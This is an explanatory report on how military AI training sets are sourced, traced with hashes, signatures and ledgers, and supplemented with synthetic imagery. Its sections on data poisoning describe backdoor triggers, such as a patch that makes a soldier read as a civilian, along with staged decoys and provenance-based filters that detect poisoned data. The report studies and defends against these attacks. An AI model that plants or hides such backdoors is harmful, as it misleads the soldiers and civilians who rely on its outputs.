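# Provenance controls and synthetic data for military AI training sets

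## Where military training data comes from and how it can mislead

A training set is the collection of examples a machine-learning model learns from. Armed forces train models to find vehicles in drone video, pick out ships and aircraft in radar images and predict when equipment will need repair. Good examples are hard to get because much of the material is secret, the events that matter most are rare, and an opponent has good reason to spoil or stage what the sensors record. Defence organisations respond in two main ways. They record the provenance of their data, meaning where each piece came from, who has handled it and what they did to it. They also make synthetic data, which are training examples produced by a simulator or a generative model rather than recorded by a sensor or written by a person.

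### An infrared detector and its examples

A detector for vehicles in infrared video outputs a box, a type such as "T-72 tank" and a confidence score for each vehicle in a frame. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, built from a collection that the US Department of Defense had released for research. The Army's night-vision laboratory had filmed military and civilian vehicles in a desert, by day and by night, at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500. Each vehicle drove in a 100-metre circle at ten miles an hour so that the camera filmed it from every side, and each recording lasted a minute.

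Every frame x comes with a label y, the answer the detector should give. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with about seven million adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the network computes a guess f(x, w) from the frame x and the weights w. A formula L turns the gap between guess and label into a penalty, and the training software nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The aim is to find the weights that make the average penalty L(f(x, w), y) over all the labeled frames as small as possible. Safdar and colleagues ran through their whole training set a hundred times.

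That formula includes only the image and the label, not the vehicle itself. Ground truth is what was really there when the camera ran, as far as someone has established it independently. In the Army's collection, label and ground truth should nearly always agree, since the organisers chose which vehicle drove the circle. Elsewhere, a label is often a judgement made from the picture. For *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) assembled five public sets of drone images. They used another AI model to propose the boxes for one set. They then checked all five by hand, added missing boxes, deleted wrong ones and masked out areas that they could not label reliably. This was careful work, but it checked the labels only against the images.

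Safdar and colleagues' detector scored 99.6 percent on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding every target and penalises false alarms, at distances the training set covered, between 1 and 2.5 kilometres. At 3 kilometres it scored 37.7 percent overall, with a high of 62.2 percent for the T-72 and only 16.3 percent for the pickup truck. The 99.6 percent figure somewhat overstates the detector's performance because the test frames at familiar distances came from the same recordings as the training frames. The Army made 18 one-minute videos of each vehicle, which works out at one for each distance by day and one by night. Even so, an extra half kilometre was enough to cause the drop at 3 kilometres, without any enemy action or labelling errors.

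### Where the data comes from

Field exercises and trials like the Army's give the cleanest labels because the organisers know what is on the range, but they require the actual equipment. A Western army that wants images of a Russian tank has to capture one, buy one or borrow one from a country that used to operate it. MSTAR, the standard public set of military radar images, came from two American defence research bodies in the late 1990s. It shows ten vehicles, nine of them Soviet designs. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that researchers were still using it as their main benchmark more than 25 years later.

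An army's own sensors collect data in combat that trials cannot supply. Ukraine has the largest known archive of such data. In March 2026 its defence minister offered allies access to millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the database, Avengers AI Labs. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a stream of data from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. British companies that develop AI for drones also have access, as Livingstone reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). The minister said in March that allies would train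 their models on a platform that does not give away sensitive data, The Straits Times reported.

Contractors also bring in data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the American firm Enabled Intelligence is to train AI models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Commercial imagery is another source. SARDet-100k, one of the public collections surveyed in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines airborne radar images with images from several satellites, including TerraSAR-X and RADARSAT-2, whose operators sell their images. Data also comes from the open web. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément describe how civilian sources such as social media yield data on military personnel. They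 ask whether anyone can still trace where such material came from and how and why it was collected.

A contractor may also deliver a finished model and keep the data. Many developers start from a foundation model, a large general model that someone else trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. One of the radar networks that Shaya tested was trained on about 180,000 radar images before Shaya adapted it to vehicles. Starting from an existing model saves time but does not always help. Safdar and colleagues got slightly better results from random weights than from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. The new owner of an adapted model also takes on the effects of training examples that it may never see.

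Even with all these sources, data on enemy equipment in combat conditions remains scarce. In *Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)*, a report from the US Army's research laboratory, Rao, de Melo and Krim (2021) called the lack of representative data the main bottleneck for military uses of machine learning. Secrecy is part of the reason, and Safdar and colleagues blame it for the shortage of labelled infrared images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) adds that many of the scenes show rare events or strictly controlled equipment, and that public sources offer little variety. Afina and Grand-Clément point out that the existing data is scattered among services, allies and companies, which follow different standards and may refuse to share it.

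Mission needs also limit what military sensors record. A drone that works at high altitude records only views from above, which are of little use for training one that flies low. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, makes this point and cites a survey of Pentagon staff in which only 13 percent of those on active duty said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

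Ukraine's archive has eased the shortage of data more than the lack of variety, because footage from one war shows only that war's terrain, seasons and equipment. Afina and Grand-Clément give the example of a program that learns to recognise combatants by the weapons they carry. It may be accurate in one region but badly wrong in another where civilians customarily carry arms.

### What infrared and radar images record

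An infrared camera like the one in the running example records the heat radiation objects give off, so it works in the dark. Engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed metal stand out against cooler ground. The same truck can therefore look quite different depending on how recently it was driven and that morning's weather, and an ordinary photograph holds little of that information.

Degraded conditions are circumstances that impair sensing or communication. For helicopter crews, the U.S. Army lists darkness, snow, rain, blowing sand, dust, fog, smoke, clouds and flat light in *Own the weather flying in degraded visual environments*. The term also covers jamming and lost data links. Infrared works in darkness, but fog, dust and humid air weaken the signal, and a target can disappear from the image when it reaches the temperature of its surroundings. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*,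 a 2026 benchmark study, measured this temperature effect on thermal video of small drones. The share of drones that a standard detector missed rose from about 38 percent to 65 percent where the temperatures converged, although other difficulties in the same scenes may account for some of the rise.

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from many echoes taken along a flight path. The radar sends out its own pulses, which pass through cloud, so it needs no daylight and weather affects it much less than a camera. Combining the echoes lets a short antenna capture as much detail as a very long one. NASA calculates in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* that a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would otherwise need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to distinguish objects 10 metres apart. However, SAR images carry a grainy pattern called speckle, tall objects can appear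 to lean over onto the ground beside them, and radio interference or deliberate jamming can spoil the picture. Zhou and colleagues stress that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Measured SAR data also costs far more to collect than photographs, and labelling it takes expertise.

### Three causes of the same mistake

If the infrared detector, now in the field, labels a T-72 as a pickup truck, the error could have arisen in three different ways, which people often confuse.

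An intruder, or an insider with access to the storage, could swap labels or edit images after the data is recorded and before training begins. Data poisoning is the deliberate adding or altering of training data to change what a model learns. Its most awkward form is the backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian (*The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, 2024). Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the trigger is rare in normal use. A tired annotator can also write the wrong label by accident, and the training software cannot distinguish that from a deliberate change. Hashes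 and digital signatures reveal whether a file has changed, so they can expose tampering if someone applied them before it took place.

Training data can also mislead when every file is exactly as the camera recorded it, because an opponent can stage the scene. Suppose an opponent parks a decoy, an object made to be mistaken for a real target, where a drone will film it. An analyst labels the image "T-72", and the pair enters the training set with an accurate record of time, place and sensor. The label is wrong, but provenance in the narrow sense does not protect against the error, since everything it records is correct. Adversary-shaped data is data whose content an opponent has influenced, whether by changing files or, as here, by staging what the sensors record.

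The remaining possibility is that no opponent interfered and the training set lacked conditions that the detector later met, like the 3-kilometre frames that Safdar and colleagues held back. Shaya's radar experiments show how hard such a gap can be to detect in a dataset that nobody has tampered with. Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle differed in ways that matched the labels. With the whole image the score was 99.1 percent, which does not reveal the shortcut.

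Shaya then trained a network on two plain scenes from ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network scored 96.8 percent on other images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent on images from factory, urban and woodland settings. Showing it only the vehicle raised the second score to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing errors in unfamiliar settings, though most of the drop remains unexplained.

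Shaya compared two training sets by testing recognition of vehicles from an angle 45 degrees away from the nearest training images of them. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When most types had them and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network mistook most of their images for the types it had seen from that angle. A military library that covers friendly vehicles thoroughly and enemy ones thinly would have a similar imbalance. Adding good data on friendly tanks could therefore make the network more likely to misidentify enemy ones, though Shaya tested only civilian vehicles.

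### Contamination in training and deception in use

All three histories concern training data, but an opponent can also deceive a finished model without touching that data. Camouflage is the oldest method. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, a 2026 paper on finding hidden vehicles, describes how warm engines and tracks reveal a vehicle under paint or foliage, and how special coatings and heat management can weaken or break up that heat signature. A tank with such a coating may slip past a detector trained on clean data. Further cleaning would not help, but adding examples of coated tanks might.

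Two kinds of attack blur the distinction between tampering during training and deception in use. A backdoor needs both stages, since attackers plant it during training and show the model the trigger in use. Decoys begin as deception in use but can later affect training. Armies retrain their models on new footage, so if an image of a dummy tank is archived as a "T-72", the next version of the detector learns from the false label.

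### Where to place trust

People who work on these problems hold roughly four positions on what a military developer should rely on. Advocates of traceability want a record of origin and handling for every item in a training set, and would exclude items nobody can trace. Advocates of synthetic data prefer to generate simulated examples of fog, jamming and decoys that no sensor recorded, because whoever builds a scene knows exactly what is in it. Many security researchers assume that some poisoned data will get through any filter, so they would test the finished model as if it were contaminated and limit the harm it can do. Others see delay as the greater danger in a war or an arms race, and would give developers fast access to data and models under light controls.

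## The case for tracing every item to its source

Training software cannot check the frames and labels it receives, so advocates of traceability would exclude any item that nobody can trace to its source. *AI Data Security* (2025) is the fullest official version of this view. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies advise developers to use authoritative sources wherever possible and to log the path that data takes through an AI system. They also advise organisations that cannot properly vet web-crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists.

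A record of origin also limits the damage when something goes wrong. An organisation that finds one poisoned frame in an archive without records has to suspect the whole archive. If it has records, it can look up the camera, contractor and analyst behind that frame and find everything else they supplied. NSA and its partners give this as one reason for keeping a provenance database. Another is that the database makes it hard for any single party to manipulate the data without leaving traces.

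Developers have to record each item's source early because they may not be able to reconstruct it later. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tried to identify which AI model had written a passage from the passage's wording. The method named the right model for 98.7 percent of the original passages, but only 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and 29.0 percent after a change of style. The passages were about financial risk, and camera images may keep more traces of the device that took them, but an opponent can also process an image to disguise its origin.

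### One infrared frame from camera to training run

The agencies list practices without working through an example. Applied to a single frame of a T-72, the practices amount to something like this.

A camera on an army range records a tank from 1,500 metres away. The recording system stores the frame with the camera's serial number and software version, the time, the place and the unit that ran the trial. A program computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If someone later brightens a single pixel, the new file's hash will look nothing like the original.

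An intruder who replaces a frame can also replace its stored hash with one computed from the new frame, so the agencies also ask for digital signatures. The camera's operator holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash h = H(x) of the frame x to produce a signature s. Anyone with the public key can check that s fits h, but nobody should be able to produce a valid s without the private key. A trusted authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to a named person or device. NSA and its partners recommend signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, which makes sense for an archive that an army may use for decades.

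Next, an analyst draws a box around the vehicle and enters "T-72 tank". The frame stays unchanged, and the label is stored in a new entry with the frame's hash, the box, the vehicle type and the time. The analyst signs this entry because the agencies want every revision signed by the person who made it. A colleague who later corrects the label signs a further entry, and the earlier one stays in the record.

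An engineer then crops the frame to the area around the tank. Under the guidance, any lasting crop, resize or flip counts as new data, so the engineer stores the crop as a separate entry with a note of what changed. A sensible design would also include the hash of the parent frame. Such links form the crop's lineage, the list of steps that produced it from the original. Temporary changes are exempt, such as the random flips and darkening that training software often applies to frames and then discards. Otherwise, a run of a hundred passes, like the one Safdar and colleagues made, could add a hundred entries for every frame.

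All entries go into an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. A common way to enforce this is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If e(n) is the hash of the n-th entry, then e(n) = H(entry n, e(n−1)), so altering entry 500 changes e(500), e(501) and every later hash. An intruder with full control of the ledger could recompute them all, so someone outside the team that runs it should keep a copy of the latest hash. The agencies accept that owners may need to delete old material, and if the ledger holds only hashes, the chain can stay intact when an image is deleted.

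Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. The agencies tell developers to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes if the check fails. This is arguably their strictest rule, and it could be expensive, because an expired certificate stops the run even if nobody has altered the data.

### Checking one image among a million

A full audit means hashing every file again. Often, though, a developer only needs to confirm that one frame belongs to the set the owner signed. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this check possible with little computation.

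The owner of an archive of 1,048,576 (2^20) frames can hash every frame, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. Each further round halves the number, and after 20 rounds in total a single hash remains, called the root. The owner needs to sign only the root.

To check one frame, a developer hashes it and requests 20 other hashes from the archive. The first is the hash of the other frame in its pair, the second covers the neighbouring pair, the third covers the neighbouring group of four, and so on up the tree. The developer combines these in order with the frame's hash to compute a root. If this matches the signed root, the frame is the one that went into the signed archive. Changing even one bit of the frame produces a different root. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 640 bytes, while a list of all the frame hashes would take about 34 megabytes. Each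 doubling of the archive adds only one hash to the proof, so a billion frames would need 30.

A defence ministry can easily handle 34 megabytes, but it may value keeping its images secret. An ally could verify one frame without seeing any of the others, because the 20 hashes reveal practically nothing about the images they were computed from. The owner still has to hash everything once, and the ally has to obtain the signed root through a channel that an intruder does not control.

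### Records that travel with the file

Images move between services, contractors and allies, but a ledger usually stays with its owner. Content credentials attach the record to the file, as metadata that software binds cryptographically to a photograph or video. They can name the device or program that made the file and list later edits. The NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking media but caution that the metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". For example, a staged picture of a dummy tank could carry a valid credential.

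Defence organisations have comparable systems, which they use largely to control who may read what. The *XML Data Encoding Specification for Trusted Data Format*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI), defines a file layout that binds statements about data to the data itself. The receiving computer can verify the markings and automate some decisions about sharing and protection that people used to make.

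NATO divides the work among several standards, which it calls STANAGs. STANAG 5636 sets a common list of descriptive fields so that users can search for data that others have posted. STANAG 4774 covers security markings, which NATO calls confidentiality labels. These are unrelated to the labels on training examples. STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind metadata to the data it describes, because a marking that is only stored beside a file can be separated from it or attached to the wrong file.

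These records usually don't cover labelling, which is a problem for training data. A frame can carry a properly bound secrecy marking but no information about who decided that it shows a T-72. The Trusted Data Format could probably carry that information too, since it binds general statements to data, but someone would have to write the statement when labelling the frame.

### From data pedigree to the federated catalogue

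The Pentagon wanted users to see where data came from long before it trained neural networks on battlefield video. Its *Net-Centric Data Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2003) made "trusted" one of seven goals for its data and explained the goal largely through pedigree. Users should be able to judge how authoritative a source is because they know its author, its publisher and any other contributing sources.

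The same strategy made the question more pressing. Analysts had been processing information before passing it on, but the department now wanted people to post data first and process it afterwards. Users would find raw data from unfamiliar offices, and its pedigree would help them choose what to use. The strategy compares the arrangement to a library. A registry sets what each catalogue card must contain, the catalogues hold the completed cards, and shared storage serves as the shelves. Each community of users would keep its own catalogue, and a central "catalog of catalogs" would link them.

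The cards had fields for origin, security, content and format, and the Department of Defense deliberately made few of them compulsory. Pedigree at this stage was only a description of the data. The strategy's passage on trust mentions security markings and tools for tracking who had opened a file, but no hash that would show whether the file had changed. The department also left accuracy outside the strategy, expecting visibility to give producers an incentive to supply better data. That may work when people read the data and complain about mistakes, but nobody gets that chance during a training run, when a wrong label just changes the model's weights.

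The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies came to share the resulting standard for describing data, according to ODNI's *DoD Discovery Metadata*. The Pentagon's current federated data catalogue still follows the 2003 plan. Each service or agency maintains a catalogue suited to its own needs, and a shared minimum of metadata lets others see its contents.

The *Data Lifecycle Management Guidebook* (2025) illustrates the work involved at one agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs Pentagon networks. Staff are to list the internal systems, outside agencies and sensor networks that may supply data, and check that each is legitimate and secure. They are to log the time, user and source of every transfer. For each new dataset, they are to record its source, arrival date and classification, and note any anomalies such as missing fields or duplicates. An investigator could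 use records like these to find the delivery in which a bad frame arrived, but would need the finer record that NSA and its partners describe to find the analyst who labelled the frame or the crops an engineer made from it.

### What is binding in late 2026

American forces are under orders to catalogue their data, but the detailed practices for signing it are voluntary. In announcing the guidance on these practices, NSA (2025) called it critically relevant to the Defense Department and its contractors but only encouraged them to follow it.

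In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* to order all its components to comply with a set of "Data Decrees". They had to maintain federated catalogues at every level of classification and deliver the current versions to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) within 30 days. A memorandum of May 2021 had already required the catalogues, so the order mainly enforced an existing requirement.

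These entries have to show what data exists, which systems hold it and how to reach it. That helps a developer find infrared footage, but it is much less than a signed history of each frame. The emphasis is on access, and the CDAO also has authority to direct the release of any department data to cleared users, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School paper, lists "aggressive data access" among the ways the department is pursuing AI at wartime speed.

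The department's own metadata documents appear to be current. In August 2026 the CDAO still listed its metadata guidance and the catalogue's minimum requirements among the resources for making data ready for AI. A 2026 version of the department-wide data strategy was pending, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy*. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The notice carried by Newsroom America mentions a new logo and web address but no change to the rules. The Trusted Data Format, in a public version from November 2021, applies to the intelligence agencies and is optional for joint and coalition forces.

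The Pentagon has not always followed the rules in practice. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* summarizes the Inspector General's audit of Advana, a platform that gathers data from more than 400 of the department's systems. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had connected 78 of 387 source systems without first agreeing on terms for sharing data. It had not set up checks that incoming data was accurate and complete, and 26 of 29 privileged users had received their access without proper request forms. Officials blamed staff turnover and said they had not thought the federal standard applied to every source system. The office disagreed with 10 of the 12 recommendations and plans to use fewer data-sharing agreements in future.

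The auditors did not examine training sets, so their findings are only indirect evidence about them. However, Advana is becoming a War Data Platform meant to speed up AI development across the department, under the order described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Split Advana Data Platform*. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 the new platform received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls. This suggests that the office can keep careful records when an audit depends on them.

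There are many sources to track. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the CDAO's data work covered 800 sources and reached about three million users by October. In the same article, Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, said the leadership expects components to share and expose their data.

### Using the source to find poison

Records of origin can also help developers find poisoned data before they train the final model. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed what they believed was the first filter to use provenance in this way. Earlier methods tested training examples one at a time, but a single bad example among a thousand barely affects a model's accuracy. The researchers reasoned that an attacker can usually take over only a few sensors or accounts,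 so poisoned examples should arrive in batches, and a whole batch has a more visible effect.

The filter groups the untrusted data by some feature of its record, such as the camera or the camera's software version. To check one camera, it trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that camera's frames, then tests both on a small set of examples that people have verified. If the model trained without that camera's frames is more accurate, the filter discards them. It then moves on to the next camera. For a million frames from 40 cameras, this takes about 40 rounds of retraining, compared with a million for a method that tests each frame separately.

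Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on small problems. In the first, 200 of 1,000 artificial data points were poison, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percent without a defence. The filter needed at least 120 verified points to improve on that, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect detection. In the second, telling handwritten fours from zeros, 90 verified examples were enough for a large improvement. It makes sense that the filter needs a fair number of verified examples, because its rule can discard a whole source over a difference of one, and with 120 examples each one accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

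When each device supplied 100 data points, the filter outperformed an older method as long as 10 to 40 percent of the devices were compromised. At half or more, it no longer helped, because both of the models it compared had then been trained largely on poisoned data. In one setting with a tenth of the devices compromised, the filter lowered accuracy from 85.8 percent with no defence to 83.4 percent, presumably because it had excluded uncompromised devices.

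A second version works without any verified examples. It divides each source's data between training and testing, and leaves out a source's own test examples when judging that source. A simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues shows why those examples are left out. Removing the poison from only the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, because wrong answers on the poisoned test examples were still scored as correct. When they removed it from the test data as well, accuracy rose to 93 percent and the filter identified the source correctly. This method only works if a record links each source's training data to its test data.

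The design assumes an opponent who wants to make the model useless overall. If the poison had planted a backdoor instead, removing its source would not raise the score unless some of the verified frames contained the trigger. In the tests, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, but a careful opponent would mix it with good data.

If a military's verified set consists of desert footage, winter footage from the one unit that sends it may seem to lower accuracy slightly. The filter would then discard the frames that a detector trained mostly on desert footage lacks.

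More recent methods are designed to need less retraining. *Traceprop* (2026) estimates the influence of each source from the model's own calculations. On three collections of credit and criminal-justice records that combined several real sources, it scored between 4 and 16 percentage points higher than a simpler method. On a fourth, a single survey that the researchers had split into "sources" afterwards, it scored 2 points lower. Grouping by source seems to help most when the groups reflect real differences in data collection.

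Other methods work backwards from a failure. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to estimate which training examples caused a wrong output, so that developers can remove their effect. Retraining without the entire set of manipulated examples removed the attack, so finding only some of them may not be enough. If the search finds one bad crop, developers can use the lineage record to find the parent frame and every other crop from it. *UTrace* (2024) deals with tracing poisoned data when several parties train a model together while keeping their data private, as allies might wish to do.

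Deleting poisoned data from the archive does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses SISA, a method that limits retraining, as a point of comparison. Developers split the data into parts, ten in this case, and train a separate model on each. When they find poisoned data, they retrain only the affected models. If every bad frame came from one camera and is in one part, retraining takes a tenth of the work. But 200 bad frames scattered at random would almost certainly reach all ten parts, so every model would need retraining. Sorting the frames by camera would keep each camera's bad frames in one part, though each model would then be trained on images from only a few cameras.

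Knowing where data came from does not prove that it had any particular effect. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines this with artificial training data whose generator records how it made each task, which lets researchers change the collection and retrain. An apparent link between a prediction and a source was not the same as an effect that survived retraining. Armstrong likewise found that identifying which model wrote a passage and identifying which passages are good to train on were separate problems.

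*DebugLM* (2026) instead teaches a language model to report tags for the groups of data behind its answers. Its premise is that the explicit link to the training data is lost when training compresses that data into weights. For a detector in the field, the ledger can therefore identify everything the model learned from, but not which frames led to a particular mistake.

### What the chain catches and what it misses

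An intact chain reveals any change made to a file after someone has signed it, including changes by people with access to the storage. It also reveals swapped downloads. Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can put a different picture there. If the makers of the list published a hash for each image, the developer's software can compare hashes during the download and discard any image that doesn't match. NSA and its partners point out that material taken straight from a web crawl lacks this protection because nobody recorded an original version to compare it with.

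Models from outside suppliers leave a larger gap. The agencies want developers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but this doesn't rule out compromised data that the developers haven't detected. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed a graph that connects datasets, software and upstream models. An investigator could use it to trace a prediction back to the data, or to find every model that used a bad dataset. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of a system's models, datasets and software, serves a similar purpose. Both depend on suppliers to provide complete information.

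The chain does not catch a wrong label that an authorised person has signed. If a tired or corrupt analyst marks the T-72 as a pickup truck, the hash still matches the frame, the signature and certificate are valid, and the ledger has no gaps, so the detector learns from the false label. The same happens if an intruder signs with a stolen key, or if an honest analyst mistakes a decoy for a tank. If someone discovers the error by other means, they can at least use the record to find everything else that the same person signed.

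In addition to keeping records, NSA and its partners recommend searching for anomalies and checking data against other sources. An army could go further and require two analysts to label each frame independently. This would roughly double the cost of labelling and expose many errors by a single careless or corrupt analyst, but it would do little about an image that misleads both analysts.

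## The case for generating conditions that were never recorded

Provenance records can confirm where an archive's frames came from but cannot supply frames that nobody recorded. Advocates of synthetic data think more careful collection will not supply them either, and that developers therefore have to generate them.

A trials team cannot schedule fog, and Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that fog keeps traffic off the roads, so foggy images tend to show fewer vehicles. The appearance of enemy equipment changes with new technology and doctrine, so even a large archive may not represent the next mission, as Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues argue in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a study from TNO. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), an article in a test-and-evaluation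 journal, warns that if an army parks its own vehicles in the open in varied terrain to film them, it could reveal its intentions.

The other argument for synthetic data is that it comes with accurate ground truth, as Rao and colleagues noted in 2021 work for the US Army. But they found no general proof that training on such data improves performance on real data. In 2023, Deng still described the use of synthetic data in international security as mostly experimental.

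### Rendering a vehicle through a simulated camera

Heslinga and colleagues made their images in Blender, a free 3D program. They placed a detailed model of a military vehicle inside a panoramic photograph, which wrapped around the scene like the inside of a sphere. The light source in the panorama, usually the sun, lit the vehicle, and a virtual camera took pictures from 10 to 100 metres away. The researchers used 100 panoramas, turned each vehicle through a full circle, tilted it, and switched between three or four surface textures and up to seven subtypes, producing 800 images of each vehicle type.

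The software can calculate the labels. A point on the vehicle X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a seven-metre hull seen from the side spans 140 pixels at 100 metres and 14 pixels at one kilometre. The software projects all the visible points and draws the smallest box that contains them. It takes the vehicle type from the name of the 3D model, so no analyst has to identify the vehicle from the image.

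Only someone who controls the scene can get these labels without manual work. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* used footage of tanks in a game engine, filmed by steering the camera by hand, and clips that other people had posted on YouTube. The researchers had no file listing where each tank stood, so they labelled every fifth or tenth frame and used software to fill in the frames between.

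Rendering an infrared image takes more information, because the result depends on how warm each surface is and how well it radiates heat. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) instead placed drone models in front of thermal-looking backgrounds and made each drone glow with a random strength, which they raised when the background was dark. They also simulated fog and added sensor noise to some of the 20,000 scenes. They acknowledge that this is not a full physical simulation. A random glow may be good enough for finding a drone against the sky, but it doesn't show where a real drone gets hot.

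### Varying the scene on purpose

Domain randomisation varies the settings of a synthetic scene so widely that the model cannot depend on any one of them. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty L(f(x, w), y) over the frames in an archive, with whatever light and terrain they show. With domain randomisation, the designer draws the settings s at random, renders a frame x(s) for each draw and minimises the average penalty over all the draws.

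Shaya's radar network could identify vehicles from the strip of ground around them because each vehicle type appeared on different ground. If a renderer picks every vehicle's background at random from the same 100 panoramas, the background is unrelated to the type, and a network can no longer lower its penalty by relying on it. The same applies to the sun's position, the paint and the distance.

The settings do not have to be realistic. A T-72 in purple stripes will never appear on a battlefield, but it makes colour useless as a clue and leaves the network to rely on shape. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026) cites several studies in which adding variation helped models cope with real images more than adding realism did. The hope is that real conditions will fall within the range the model has already seen.

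Randomisation also removes clues that a model may need. At the US Army workshop that Rao and colleagues summarised, the computer scientist Trevor Darrell said that ignoring rotation helps a model recognise flowers but can make it worse at recognising objects that normally appear one way up. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter before randomising the rest.

### Altering a real recording

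A real frame contains clutter, terrain and sensor noise, which are hard to simulate. A designer can keep all of these and change one thing, such as the weather or the paint on a vehicle.

Inpainting replaces part of an image, for instance by putting a tank in an empty field. Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues explain in *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI* that this is useful because drones, satellites and the web supply plenty of backgrounds, while pictures of the right vehicles are scarce. Heslinga and colleagues did something similar with sonar, inserting more than 1,000 simulated echoes from two dummy unexploded bombs into real recordings. They varied the angle, burial depth and type of seabed.

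Other methods change the whole frame. Eker and colleagues trained software on paired colour and infrared images, then used it to turn colour drone footage into synthetic infrared. The vehicles stay in place, so boxes drawn around them in the colour frame can carry over to the infrared one.

An altered frame keeps the original's label. The label stays correct as long as the object is in the same place and still recognisable, but fog can make it unrecognisable.

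### Putting a T-72 in fog

Fog weakens the light coming from an object and adds light of its own, which droplets scatter towards the camera. The standard formula for each pixel is

I = J·t + A(1−t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness in the resulting foggy image. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls as the distance d increases or as β, which measures how thick the fog is, increases.

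Suppose visibility is 1 kilometre. A traditional definition of visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps 2 percent of its contrast. Setting exp(−β × 1) = 0.02 gives β ≈ 3.9 per kilometre. For a T-72 at 500 metres, t = exp(−3.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14.

On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, suppose the tank is 50, the earth bank directly behind it is 125 and the fog is 200. The tank becomes 50 × 0.14 + 200 × 0.86 = 179, and the bank becomes about 190. The difference between them shrinks from 75 to about 10.5, or 14 percent of its original value. The choice of A does not affect this result, because the fog adds the same amount of light to both, which cancels in the subtraction.

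The result depends on how visibility is defined. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), an early study of fog simulation, uses a threshold of 5 percent instead of 2. That makes β about 3.0, and the tank keeps 22 percent of its contrast. Two archives could both label their images "1 km visibility" and contain noticeably different fog, so recording β is safer.

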